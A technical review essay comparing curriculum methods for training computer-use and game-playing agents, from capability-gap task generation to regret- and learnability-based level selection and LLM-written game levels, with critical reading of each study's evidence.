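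He and colleagues attribute the differences to the kind of work each application requires. Many Chrome tasks match a single tool, so the agent mainly has to learn the tool's name and how to call it. VS Code depends more on precise clicking, which is hard to learn from a few demonstrations, and keyboard shortcuts avoid the clicking. Calc needs long chains of tool calls that read cells, compute something and write the result back. Training on Claude's demonstrations reduced the agent's share of tool calls on Calc from 61.5% to 47.8%, moving it away from tools it was already using.

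The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The VS Code results differ from the baseline by three tasks in each direction. If the two runs were independent samples of 30 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 13 points, larger than the observed difference of 10 points.

The agent also needs some ability to call tools before the loop can help. He et al. tried an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which used tools for only 6.6% of its actions on Chrome. Stored rules lowered its success rate from 48.9% to 40.0%, and it lacked the tool-call format needed for training on the demonstrations.

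### What produced the Chrome gain?

The profile and the test use the same tasks. In the published algorithm, Claude demonstrates the seed tasks, and the agent's results on them form the profile. The success rates in the table are also for the seed tasks, and He and colleagues report no results on held-out tasks. Training on Chrome began with 44 demonstrations for 45 tasks, so the agent had probably seen a worked solution to almost every task in its test. The stored rules have the same weakness, since the print dialog was one of the test tasks.

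The 77.8% therefore measures how well the agent learned tasks it had been shown, and may not carry over to new ones. The results on VS Code and Calc also look worse in this light, because the agent solved slightly fewer test tasks after training on demonstrations of those same tasks.

The timing also counts against the gap analysis. The bookmark tasks date from the second iteration, so they cannot have contributed to the peak in the Chrome success rate, which came after the first. In the first iteration, tool calls fell from 43.7% to 36.3% of the agent's actions, which widened the tool-use gap, yet the success rate rose by 17.8 points. By the third iteration, tool calls had risen to 55.8% of actions, closer to the target, but the success rate was no higher than after the first. The later tasks may have made the agent faster, since its total actions on the test fell from 243 to 163.

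He and colleagues did not compare their agent with one trained on the same number of random tasks, so the gain could come from demonstrations of any kind. They also report the best of up to three iterations, chosen on the test tasks, which favours lucky results. The Chrome gain of eight tasks is just under two standard errors if the two runs count as independent samples. A task-by-task comparison could be more precise, but would need the individual results. The skill gaps are noisier still, because 45 tasks across six skills leave only seven or eight per skill if each task counts towards one skill.

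Another concern is that Claude was both demonstrator and judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. In two of the three pairings, each judge clearly favoured the model trained on its own answers. With GPT-4o and Gemini, a judge's win rate for its own student was on average 24% above the mean of the two judges' win rates for that student. The effect disappeared when the students saw example answers in their prompts instead of being fine-tuned on them. By analogy, such a bias would favour He and colleagues' trained agent over the one with stored rules.

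The bias probably isn't large enough to explain the whole Chrome result. Li and colleagues studied written answers, and found the least bias on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems. Checking whether Chrome has saved a bookmark is more like marking one of those questions than judging style. The bias also can't explain why the trained agent did worse on VS Code. However, Claude was instructed to consider both whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had used tools effectively, so an agent that imitates Claude's use of tools might score higher.

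### Aiming for a middle range

With a fixed target, a skill gets more new tasks the further its success rate falls below the target. Two other methods use the success rate to adjust task difficulty instead. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) describes an Amazon system that generates training environments for tool-using agents. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents ACuRL, a curriculum for agents that work on the screen. The table compares what the three methods do at different success rates, with an illustrative target of 80% for EE-MCP.

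| Success rate | EE-MCP | AutoGym | ACuRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gap of 70 points, so many new tasks | Makes this type of task easier | Writes a simpler task for one skill the original needs |
| 50% | Gap of 30 points, so some new tasks | Keeps the difficulty | Writes a task of similar difficulty in a new setting |
| 90% | No gap | Makes this type of task harder | Writes a much harder task with a different goal |

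AutoGym starts each task from a blueprint that specifies the solution, the data the environment must contain and the checks for success. It then builds the environment to match, which makes unsolvable tasks less likely. Separate settings control how many steps of reasoning a task needs, which capabilities it exercises, how much information the request leaves out and how many misleading records the environment contains.

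After each round, AutoGym averages the agent's success by capability. It relaxes the settings for capabilities that average below 0.30 and tightens them for capabilities above 0.80. Noronha and colleagues limit the size of each change to keep the difficulty from swinging between rounds.

AutoGym also analyses how the agent fails. In one example, agents had to check whether a group of suppliers was delivering on time. They often used an 85% threshold from a different measure instead of the correct 90%, and read only the first 50 of 96 relevant records. The next round contained more tasks with competing thresholds and several pages of results. AutoGym therefore directs practice towards weaknesses, as gap weighting does, but the success band limits how hard the tasks can get.

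ACuRL applies its rule to individual tasks. The agent first explores an application and looks through sample documents. GPT-5 uses what the agent finds to write a preliminary set of tasks covering the application's basic actions. The agent never trains on this set. Its results on the set measure its starting ability and determine the first 256 training tasks. After 75 training steps with GRPO, the agent attempts each of these 256 tasks eight times, and GPT-5 uses the success rates to write the next set.

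When the success rate is below 30%, GPT-5 looks for a skill that the task depends on and writes a separate, realistic task to practise it. Above 70%, it must write a harder task with a new goal, not just a longer version of the old one. Between 30% and 70%, it keeps the difficulty about the same but changes the document, the user or the purpose. Xue and colleagues chose this range because a model trained with GRPO learns most from tasks with a success rate near 50%.

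With eight attempts, the middle range means three, four or five successes. Because the sample is small, a task with a true success rate of exactly 50% has a 29% chance of landing outside the range. Such a mistake does fairly little harm because it affects only the next version of that task, whereas a wrong skill average in EE-MCP or AutoGym can shift a whole group of new tasks.

### AutoGym's settings change difficulty, but not always usefully

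Noronha and colleagues did not compare their curriculum with the same system running without feedback. Their closest comparison was between office tasks generated with two groups of settings, which they chose by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 and a weaker open model, gpt-oss-120b, attempted each task eight times. The table shows how many tasks fell into each range of average scores.

| Settings | Model | Below 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
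|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| Harder | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 10.0% | 51.0% |
| Easier | gpt-oss-120b | 33.4% | 40.5% | 26.1% |
| Harder | gpt-oss-120b | 70.0% | 17.0% | 13.0% |

The settings control task difficulty. Under the harder settings, the share of tasks in the middle range fell from 34.7% to 10.0%, although Noronha and colleagues say these settings produce more tasks near the limit of Claude's ability. Most of the tasks that left the range became too hard. The easier settings therefore look better for reinforcement learning with both models. This is a good reason to change the settings in small steps.

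A low score may also mean that a task is broken. Claude scored below 0.30 on 57% of the first 350 tasks from the harder settings. The system repaired tasks with missing data, wrong answers or faulty checks and discarded the ones it couldn't fix. Claude scored below 0.30 on 39% of the remaining 280. A curriculum based on a profile from the first set of results would have targeted weaknesses that Claude didn't have. Broken tasks are just as serious a problem when gaps are measured against a fixed target, since a broken task produces the largest possible gap.

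Noronha and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-120b often failed at tasks involving dates, schedules and time zones, so they generated 100 more of them, of which 92 remained after repairs. gpt-oss-120b scored below 0.80 on about 41% of these tasks, and Claude on about 11%. This is consistent with the tasks targeting a weakness of gpt-oss-120b, but weaker models do worse on most tasks, and gpt-oss-120b did better on these than on either set of office tasks. It is hard to tell how well the system targeted the weakness without a comparison to untargeted tasks of the same structure.

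The only training result is for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 600 generated instruction-following tasks. Its reward rose over 500 steps of GRPO, so it could learn from the tasks. Noronha and colleagues report no matching run on random tasks and no results on held-out tasks.

### Feedback against no feedback

Xue and colleagues did make this comparison. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model for operating computers, on LibreOffice's presentation program, Impress. In one control, GPT-5 wrote new tasks for each round without seeing the agent's results. In the other, the agent kept training on the first round's tasks. They tested the agent on a separate set of 107 tasks from existing benchmarks, scored by fixed rules instead of a language model. Before training, the agent solved 31.1% of them.

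| Training tasks | After 75 steps | After 150 steps | After 225 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks with feedback | 34.2% | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| New tasks without feedback | 29.8% | 33.6% | 36.4% |
| First-round tasks throughout | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.6% |

Training raised the success rate by 9.6 points with feedback and 5.3 points without it, so more than half of the larger gain came from practice on new tasks in the same program. The new tasks mattered because an agent that kept repeating the first set lost most of its early gain.

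Surprisingly, the curriculum was already 4.4 points ahead after the first 75 steps, when the only feedback came from the preliminary assessment. From then on, the agent gained 6.5 points with feedback and 6.6 without. In this experiment, a single assessment before training seems to have provided the whole benefit, and the updates after each round added nothing measurable. The final difference is about five test tasks in one application, so a larger experiment might find a benefit from later updates.

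Xue and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B, the model family and size that He and colleagues used, and its success rate on Calc rose from 15.3% to 24.2%. The two Calc results aren't directly comparable because the tests and available actions differ. But Xue and colleagues' agent learned from its own rollouts, which avoids the problem of imitating actions beyond its ability.

A larger experiment on phone apps found a similar advantage for feedback. In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 50 apps as simulations from recordings of people using them. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,280 tasks. It then solved 48.7% of their benchmark, which had 1,044 tasks that they didn't use for training or task generation. They continued training four copies of the model for the same number of steps, each with a different source of tasks, and repeated the training with three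 random seeds.

| Source of tasks | Success rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Generated with feedback on the agent's results | 61.1% | 12.4 points |
| Same generator without feedback | 56.9% | 8.2 points |
| Original tasks with different names and items | 55.3% | 6.6 points |
| Original tasks again | 52.2% | 3.5 points |

Feedback added 4.2 points, about a third of the total gain. This is close to the 4.3 points on Impress, although the applications and the methods for generating tasks differed. Feedback also helped on a separate phone benchmark, where the agent solved 25.2% of tasks with it and 22.2% without.

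Wang and colleagues measured how much the agent could learn from each kind of task by giving it four attempts. About three quarters of the tasks generated with feedback produced clearly different rewards across attempts, compared with slightly less than half of those generated without it. The new candidate tasks also became harder for this agent in particular. Its success rate fell from 41% in the first batch to 29% in the second, while a stronger model's rate fell only from 71% to 66%, so most of the tasks were still solvable.

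As in Liang and colleagues' comparison on Big-Math, much of the advantage may come from better-matched difficulty rather than practice on the right skills. Unlike the other generator, the one with feedback could also revise tasks that were too easy, though it revised only about one in seven. Separating these effects would require training the agent on tasks from the generator without feedback, filtered to have the same mix of success rates as the other generator's tasks.

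## Game levels chosen by value error, regret and learnability

He and colleagues compare a capability profile to a value function, an idea they take from reinforcement learning, where researchers have long trained agents on games and simulated robots. In that field a training task is usually a level, such as a maze with a particular arrangement of walls. Several methods use the agent's value function to choose its next level, so they are a good test of whether low values are a sensible guide to what an agent should practise.

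### Value functions and policy iteration

A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state of the environment if it keeps following its current policy. The total usually discounts later rewards by a factor slightly below 1. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit of a maze and nothing otherwise, then without discounting, the value of a position is the probability that the agent reaches the exit from there. If it succeeds in 30% of attempts from the entrance, the entrance has a value of 0.3.

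Policy iteration improves a policy by alternating two steps. Policy evaluation computes the value of every state under the current policy. Policy improvement then switches each state's action to the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. If turning left at a junction leads to a square with a value of 0.2 and turning right leads to one with a value of 0.7, the new policy turns right. The change alters the values, so evaluation starts again. In an environment with known rules and a finite number of states and actions, no round makes the policy worse from any state, and the process ends with an optimal policy.

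Most games have too many states for this, so a neural network estimates the values from the agent's rollouts. The temporal-difference error measures how far off an estimate was at a single step. It is the reward at that step plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. If the agent moves from a square it values at 0.3 to one it values at 0.5, with no reward or discounting, the error is +0.2. Large errors mean that a level turned out differently from what the network estimated, which suggests that the agent could still learn from it.

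### A teacher that designs levels

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem of choosing levels its current name, unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls. A program called the teacher sets these parameters to suit the agent in training, called the student.

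The simplest teacher samples levels uniformly, a method called domain randomisation. Walls in random positions rarely form a real maze, so the student gets little practice at navigating one. A worst-case teacher tries to minimise the student's reward, so its best strategy is to build levels in which no path leads to the goal.

Dennis and colleagues proposed regret as a compromise. Regret is the difference between the best return (total discounted reward) achievable on a level and the student's return. An impossible level has zero regret because even a perfect player would do no better than the student.

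The best achievable return is usually unknown, so the PAIRED method estimates it with a second agent. In each round, the teacher builds a level, and the student and the second agent each play it several times. The estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the student's average return. The teacher and the second agent train to increase this difference, while the student trains to reduce it. The teacher gets no reward for a level that neither agent can solve or that both always solve. As the student masters the simple levels, the teacher can keep getting reward only by building harder ones.

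Dennis and colleagues also proved that if some policy succeeds on every solvable level, and the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart, then any policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret succeeds on every solvable level. However, nothing guarantees that training will reach such a policy.

### Replaying and editing random levels

PAIRED's teacher is hard to train because it must place dozens of walls before it receives any reward. Prioritised level replay doesn't use a trained teacher. It generates random levels, has the student play each one, and stores the highest-scoring levels in a buffer. The student then trains on stored levels, with priority for those with high scores or those it hasn't played recently.

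An early version of the score was the average magnitude of the value error over the steps of a rollout. The error at each step is the sum of the discounted temporal-difference errors from that step to the end. Without discounting, this sum equals the return the student went on to get minus the return it had estimated.

Two later scores are meant to estimate regret. Positive value loss counts only the steps where the student did better than estimated. Maximum Monte Carlo is the student's best return so far on the level minus its value estimate, averaged over the steps of the rollout.

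ACCEL adds editing to level replay. It makes a few random changes to high-scoring levels, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the new levels that score well. Over many edits, simple levels can become complicated ones. ACCEL scores levels the same way level replay does.

### Four levels compared

Suppose the student gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, without discounting. It always solves the first level and solves the second half the time. It has never solved the third, although a path to the goal exists, and the fourth is impossible to solve. The table shows how each score rates these levels. The table's values for positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo use only the first step of a rollout and assume that the student's value estimates are accurate. The first row is the gap between the student's success rate and a target of 100%.

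| Score | Always solved | Solved half the time | Never solved but solvable | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| True regret | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIRED's estimate of regret | 0 | 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 0 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | Positive if practice helps | Usually 0 | 0 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

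The gap and true regret differ only on the impossible level, so gap weighting is the same as regret weighting if every task is solvable and the target is 100%. PAIRED's estimate for the third level depends on whether the second agent can solve it.

Positive value loss equals learnability when the student's value estimate is accurate. If the student succeeds with probability p, each success exceeds the estimate by 1−p and failures don't count, so the average is p(1−p).

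The match depends on accurate value estimates, which a student may lack if it sees only the area around it and can't tell the levels apart. Suppose it solves 80% of all its levels and estimates a value of 0.8 at the start of each one. Each success then exceeds the estimate by 0.2, so positive value loss becomes 0.2 × p. The level it always solves scores 0.2, twice as much as the one it solves half the time. Maximum Monte Carlo gives both levels 0.2, so neither score can pick out the frontier level.

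### Regret estimates that favoured mastered levels

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in practice. Its main test was JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot drives to a goal and detects obstacles only with a distance sensor. The researchers collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1, and calculated each level's scores. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many solved levels scored as highly as frontier levels. The researchers suspected that the value estimates were poor because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

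They also looked at the levels that each method stored during training. The table shows averages over all of training. The figures for random levels come from a student that trained on levels with high learnability, so comparisons with them are only approximate.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69% | 0.01 |
| Level replay, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
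| Level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Chosen for learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

A collection of levels would have a mean learnability of 0.01 if the student solved 4% of them half the time and always solved or always failed each of the others. The levels chosen by estimated regret were therefore easier than random ones but hardly more useful for learning.

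### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford and colleagues proposed a simpler method. In JaxNav, the student tries 5,000 random levels, and the software calculates each level's learnability from the student's success rate. The student trains on the 100 most learnable levels for 50 updates, then tries a new set of random levels.

To test reliability, they drew 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each trained agent ten times on every one. They then reran each agent on the levels where it had done worst to measure its success rate there. The second run matters because some levels end up among the worst by chance, as some skills do in a benchmark profile.

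With one robot, all methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but sampling for learnability did better on the worst levels. With four robots, it clearly beat level replay and ACCEL, neither of which did better than uniform sampling. In mazes, most methods performed similarly on hand-designed tests, and sampling for learnability again led on the worst levels. It also beat level replay and uniform sampling on XLand-Minigrid, a collection of three million small games with different rules.

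The score seems to have been the main problem with the earlier methods. When Rutherford and colleagues used learnability as the score in level replay and ACCEL, both did better than they had with maximum Monte Carlo.

True regret also worked well with one robot. The researchers generated only solvable levels and scored each one by 1−p, which matched the results of sampling for learnability. When they used the same score without excluding impossible levels, the student did poorly because those levels scored highest. Since 1−p is also the gap to a target of 100%, this is a direct test of gap weighting, which worked only when every level was solvable. The good result may not carry over to language-model agents with pass-or-fail rewards, because the robot gets a small reward for moving closer to the goal and can therefore learn from a level it has never solved.

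Rutherford and colleagues then tried other scores that are zero for levels the student always or never solves:

- **The same score for every frontier level.** This did worse than learnability but better than all the regret estimates, both in JaxNav and on XLand-Minigrid.
- **Higher scores for lower success rates.** This did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but badly on XLand-Minigrid.
- **Higher scores for higher success rates.** This did much worse than learnability in JaxNav but came closest to it on XLand-Minigrid.
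- **A curve like learnability's with its peak elsewhere.** In JaxNav, a peak at a success rate of 0.6 worked best and one at 0.99 did badly.

A good part of the benefit therefore came from leaving out levels with nothing to learn, and the exact curve mattered less. Learnability was the safest choice across the two games.

The method needs extra rollouts to measure success rates. In the mazes, these took only 2.2 seconds of a 37.9-second training cycle, because the simulator can run up to 25,000 levels in parallel and the student doesn't learn from these rollouts. Language-model agents don't have this advantage, since generating rollouts takes a large share of their training compute.

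### A better estimate of regret

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) tested the same scores in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes of this kind, the student can walk around the door, but in the test mazes it had to find the key first.

The older estimates are bad at finding the few random mazes that require the key. Positive value loss is high when the student does better than expected, but the student usually does worse than expected on a hard level. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one good rollout, which is rare on the hardest levels. PAIRED's second agent trains on the same levels as the student, so it doesn't learn to use the key either. As a result, the estimated regret is low on levels where the true regret is high.

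The new estimate, maximised negative advantage, is based on good positions that the student failed to use. Suppose the student's value estimate is 0.3 at the entrance and rises to 0.8 when the student brings the key to the door, but the student then fails to open it. If the maze has no randomness, a perfect player could repeat the same moves up to the door and do at least as well from there as the student usually does. If the value estimates are correct, the best achievable return is therefore at least 0.8, and the student's regret at the entrance is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

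The full score averages similar comparisons from every step of the rollout. Each of these subtracts the return estimated from what happened next, instead of the value at the starting point. An overoptimistic value estimate could still give an impossible level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level that the student has never solved. In practice, the new estimate therefore ignores solvable levels that the student has not yet solved, as learnability does.

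The table shows average success rates on hand-designed test levels over eight training runs. In the third game, Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

| Method | Plain mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Sampling for learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| Level replay, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| Level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% | 36% |
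| Level replay, new estimate | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, new estimate | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| Trained teacher, new estimate | 96% | 93% | 49% |

In the mazes with a key, level replay with either of the older estimates did much worse than uniform sampling. With the new estimate, it beat sampling for learnability by 16 points. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability falls short because it depends only on whether the student succeeded, not on what happened along the way. A student may also solve a maze half the time for reasons unrelated to the key, such as a long path, so learnability can select levels of the right difficulty that don't exercise the missing skill.

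The ranking changed in Sokoban. A single unreachable box makes a level impossible, so most random levels can't be solved, and sampling for learnability made almost no progress. ACCEL with the maximum Monte Carlo score did best, probably because it can add or remove one box at a time, raising the difficulty gradually. The researchers reused their maze settings, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage. Still, no score was best in all three games.

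The trained teacher in the last row builds each level while the student explores it, filling in only the squares that come into view. The teacher can then receive a reward for each part of the level rather than a single one at the end. This helped most in larger mazes, where random generation rarely produces a level that requires the key. After training in mazes of 21 by 21 squares, students with this teacher solved 80% of the key tests, compared with 43% for level replay and 31% for ACCEL, when all three methods used the new estimate. Training with this teacher took about 26 hours per run, compared with 7 for level replay.

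### High regret on levels that can't improve

Even a perfect measure of regret can lead to a bad curriculum. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped corridor with the goal at one end of the crossbar. The student can't see which end it is, and gets a reward of 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. It gets 0 on average by guessing. A player who knew where the goal was would get 1, so the student's regret is 1 however much it practises.

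Suppose the environment also contains ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal. Regret on these mazes cannot exceed 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret will eventually choose only T-shaped levels, where the student has nothing left to learn, and neglect the mazes, where it could still learn. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Learnability has the same weakness here as with a coin toss, because a student that guesses succeeds half the time. A customer-service task could cause the same problem if the request leaves out a detail the agent can't find out.

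Beukman and colleagues proposed training in stages. Once training has settled on the levels with the highest regret, their method fixes the student's behaviour in the situations that arise there, then starts a new contest between teacher and student over the remaining levels. They proved that results on the earlier levels stay the same and that the worst regret on the remaining ones can't increase from one stage to the next. In their experiments, students trained this way kept improving after ordinary regret-based training had stalled. The method assumes that each contest runs until neither side can improve, which is rarely practical in a large environment.

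### Is a profile a value function?

He and colleagues describe their loop as a form of policy iteration. Measuring the agent's profile corresponds to policy evaluation, and training the agent on new tasks corresponds to policy improvement.

The first half of the comparison is sound. If a rollout earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with no discounting, the value of a task's starting state is the agent's success rate on that task. A skill's success rate is the average of these values over its tasks, so three tasks with values of 1, 0.5 and 0 give 50%. The profile's success rates are therefore averages of a value function, but the share of tool calls is not, because it does not measure reward.

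The second half doesn't work because the profile lacks the information that policy improvement needs. Policy improvement compares the possible actions in each state, using the values of the states they lead to. Suppose that a browser agent succeeds 40% of the time after opening a menu and 90% of the time after calling a bookmark tool. Policy improvement would switch to the tool, but a success rate for the whole skill doesn't show which action works better.

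Policy improvement steers an agent towards states with high values, while gap analysis steers its training towards tasks with low values. The two aren't in conflict, because an agent can choose its actions but not the tasks its users set. But policy iteration gives no reason to train on the weakest tasks, since the standard version updates every state in each round and has no step for choosing what to practise. Policy iteration's guarantee against getting worse doesn't carry over to gap analysis either. On VS Code, He and colleagues' agent solved fewer tasks after training than before.

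A low value also doesn't mean that training will help. A level the agent is about to learn and a level nobody can solve may both have a value of zero. The developer needs to know the expected improvement, which is the success rate on the target tasks after practice minus the success rate now. This depends on the agent's current ability, the training algorithm and how well the practice carries over to other tasks.

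Learnability captures part of this. Rutherford and colleagues interpret p as the chance that a rollout on a level gives the student a success to learn from, and 1−p as the room for improvement. The product p(1−p) roughly estimates the expected improvement on that level but leaves out any effect on other levels.

### Rewarding the teacher for the student's improvement

A more direct approach is to measure improvement and use it as the teacher's reward. *POWERPLAY* (2011) already describes agents that are rewarded for learning progress, which encourages them to invent the tasks they expect to learn the most from.

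*Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2025) tested how well regret predicts improvement. In a spacecraft-landing game, students tended to improve more after training on levels with high regret, but the results varied widely. The paper therefore rewarded the teacher with the student's return on a level after training minus its return before. This comparison needs only an older copy of the student, whereas PAIRED trains a second agent.

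Their teacher produced better students than PAIRED in simulated walking, car racing and mazes. In the mazes, even a version that also favoured varied levels only matched uniform sampling or did somewhat better. The comparison did not include level replay or ACCEL. Their formula measures improvement only on the level the student has just practised, so the teacher gets the same reward whether or not the skill is useful on other levels.

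SHED, the method in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026), measures improvement across a whole profile by testing the student on a fixed set of 10 or 15 levels before and after each round of practice. The teacher's reward is the sum of the changes in the student's scores, minus a penalty for uneven changes. Gains of 10 points on each of three levels have the same total as a gain of 30 points on one level, but only the second incurs the penalty.

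SHED makes the comparison with a value function hold by treating the profile as the state and the choice of the next training level as the action. The teacher learns the value of each choice, which is the total future improvement it can expect. Leaving aside discounting and the penalty, the rewards add up to the student's final scores minus its starting scores. The teacher can therefore choose a level that brings no immediate improvement if it prepares the student for larger gains later. Gap weighting can't do this because it uses only the current profile. Khan and colleagues describe DataEnvGym in similar terms, with the student's performance as the teacher's reward.

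A teacher of this kind needs a lot of training data. SHED's teacher trained 50 students in turn, on 50 levels each. SHED supplemented the resulting data with the output of a generative model trained to predict how a student's profile changes after practice on a given level.

Students taught by SHED's fully trained teacher did better on new levels than students trained with uniform sampling, PAIRED or ACCEL in all three games tested. But the conditions favored SHED, because each student trained for only 1,000 updates, compared with 30,000 in ACCEL's original experiments, and SHED's teacher had learned from 49 earlier students. The approach makes most sense for a developer who wants to train many similar agents, because they can all use the same teacher.

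*All Life is Problem Creation* (2025) trains a teacher, called the proposer, to create mazes that maximise the student's performance gain on a target task. The proposer first observes how the student behaves in a few diagnostic mazes, then uses this behaviour as a profile for generating new ones. The generated mazes differed from the target mazes, but students learned faster with them than by training on the target mazes. They also learned faster on other kinds of mazes. A teacher that uses only regret or learnability cannot target a particular task in this way, because both scores rate a level without regard to any other task.

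Performance gains take many rollouts to measure. If a round of practice raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 51%, a developer would need about 20,000 test rollouts before the practice and another 20,000 after it to measure the gain with a standard error of half a percentage point. A fast maze simulator can run these in seconds. For an agent that operates real software, they would probably cost far more than the practice itself, so developers of such agents mostly have to rely on substitutes such as learnability.

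## Game worlds written in code from a skill profile

ACCEL edits its levels at random, then tests whether each edit was useful. A language model can make targeted changes if its prompt lists what the agent can and can't yet do. Survival games are convenient for testing this because they divide progress into named achievements, such as collecting coal or making a sword. The agent's success rates on these achievements form a capability profile that a language model can read directly.

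### EnvGen: adjusting a game's settings

*EnvGen* (Zala, Cho and colleagues, 2024) was the first of these systems. It trained a small agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game with 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. To make an iron pickaxe, for example, the agent first needs a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe, a furnace, coal and iron. An agent that explores at random almost never completes the whole sequence, so it gets little practice at the later steps.

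GPT-4 Turbo made these steps easier to reach by filling in a form that set the terrain, how common coal and iron were, which items the agent started with, and other features of the game. The agent trained in four such worlds, then in the ordinary game. Zala and colleagues measured its success rate on each achievement in the ordinary game and added the results to the prompt, in the form "collect coal: 38% ± 6%". GPT-4 Turbo then filled in the form again. After four cycles, the agent trained for another million steps in the ordinary game, and only those million steps counted towards its score.

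The table compares this method with others that use the same number of training steps. For the easy-to-hard and hardest-first curricula, GPT-4 Turbo generated worlds at random, and the researchers sorted them by how well an agent did in them.

| Training worlds | Score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game only | 26.4% | 12.1 |
| Random worlds, easy to hard | 26.8% | 12.7 |
| Random worlds, hardest first | 26.8% | 12.2 |
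| Designed worlds, never changed | 29.9% | 12.6 |
| Designed worlds, adapted to the profile | 32.2% | 12.6 |

Adapting the worlds added 2.3 points to the score, about 40% of the total gain over the ordinary game. The average reward, which mostly counts achievements per game, was the same with and without adaptation. The score can still rise because it is a geometric mean, which gives extra weight to rare achievements. Raising one achievement from 1% to 5% adds nearly twice as much to the logarithm of the score as raising another from 50% to 90%. Adaptation therefore seems to have spread the agent's successes over more of the difficult achievements without increasing the total number of successes. The averages cover 30 runs, but these started from only three sets of generated worlds, so the difference is less certain than it would be if all 30 runs were independent.

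Choosing the worlds where the agent did worst hardly helped, which fits the earlier results on gap weighting. The language model's knowledge of the game mattered more. When Zala and colleagues replaced the names of settings and items with labels such as "parameter2" and "item4", the score fell from 32.2% to 28.5%, below the score with unchanging worlds. Feedback that the agent is bad at collecting coal is little use to a model that can't identify which setting controls coal.

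### Two summaries for each new level

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) replaced the form with executable code. Its system, DiCode, generates levels for Craftax, a larger version of Crafter with nine floors and 67 achievements. The language model, Qwen3-235B, can place any block, monster or item, change rules such as how much damage monsters do, and choose which achievements complete the level. The game engine stays the same.

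For each new level, DiCode picks an earlier one as its parent and writes two short summaries of the agent's results, one listing its success rates on the parent level and the other its success rates in the full game. In an example from the paper, the agent reaches the level's goal in 45% of attempts. It collects wood in 100%, places a crafting table in 85.5% and makes a wooden pickaxe in 45%. The separate rates show that most failed attempts get as far as the table but not the pickaxe, which the overall rate alone would not show.

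The prompt gives the two texts different roles. The model should use the full-game rates to decide which skill matters, and the parent level as evidence of what the agent can already do. A low rate on the parent level may only mean that the level was badly designed, so the prompt warns against correcting a weakness that doesn't appear in the full game. It then offers four choices:

- **Persist:** keep the goal but make it easier to reach.
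- **Simplify:** go back to a prerequisite, if the agent failed completely.
- **Expand:** add one new requirement.
- **Vary:** change the layout or difficulty, if the agent does well on the level but badly in the full game.

This addresses the partial refunds problem, where the largest gap was in a skill the agent had never managed. The full-game rates determine which skills to train, and basing each new level on a parent level keeps it close to something the agent can already do.

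The success rates are only informative if the agent is trying to reach the goal. Craftax gives rewards for many easy actions, and an agent could collect these and ignore the goal, which would make the level look too hard. DiCode therefore adds a bonus for reaching the goal, equal to at least twice the agent's recent average return in the full game.

### From description to code

The model first writes its reasoning and a description of the new level, including exact quantities and positions. It then turns the description into a Python program, using the game's code and some similar levels as examples. The software runs each program briefly and discards those that crash, which leaves about 60%. DiCode requests 12 programs to fill 10 places in each batch and fills any remaining places with older levels.

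All levels go into an archive, which the agent revisits through prioritised level replay. Learnability, the score that did well in the robot and maze experiments, determines which levels the agent practises again and which ones DiCode extends. At least 20% of training always takes place in the full game, which also supplies the rates for the second summary.

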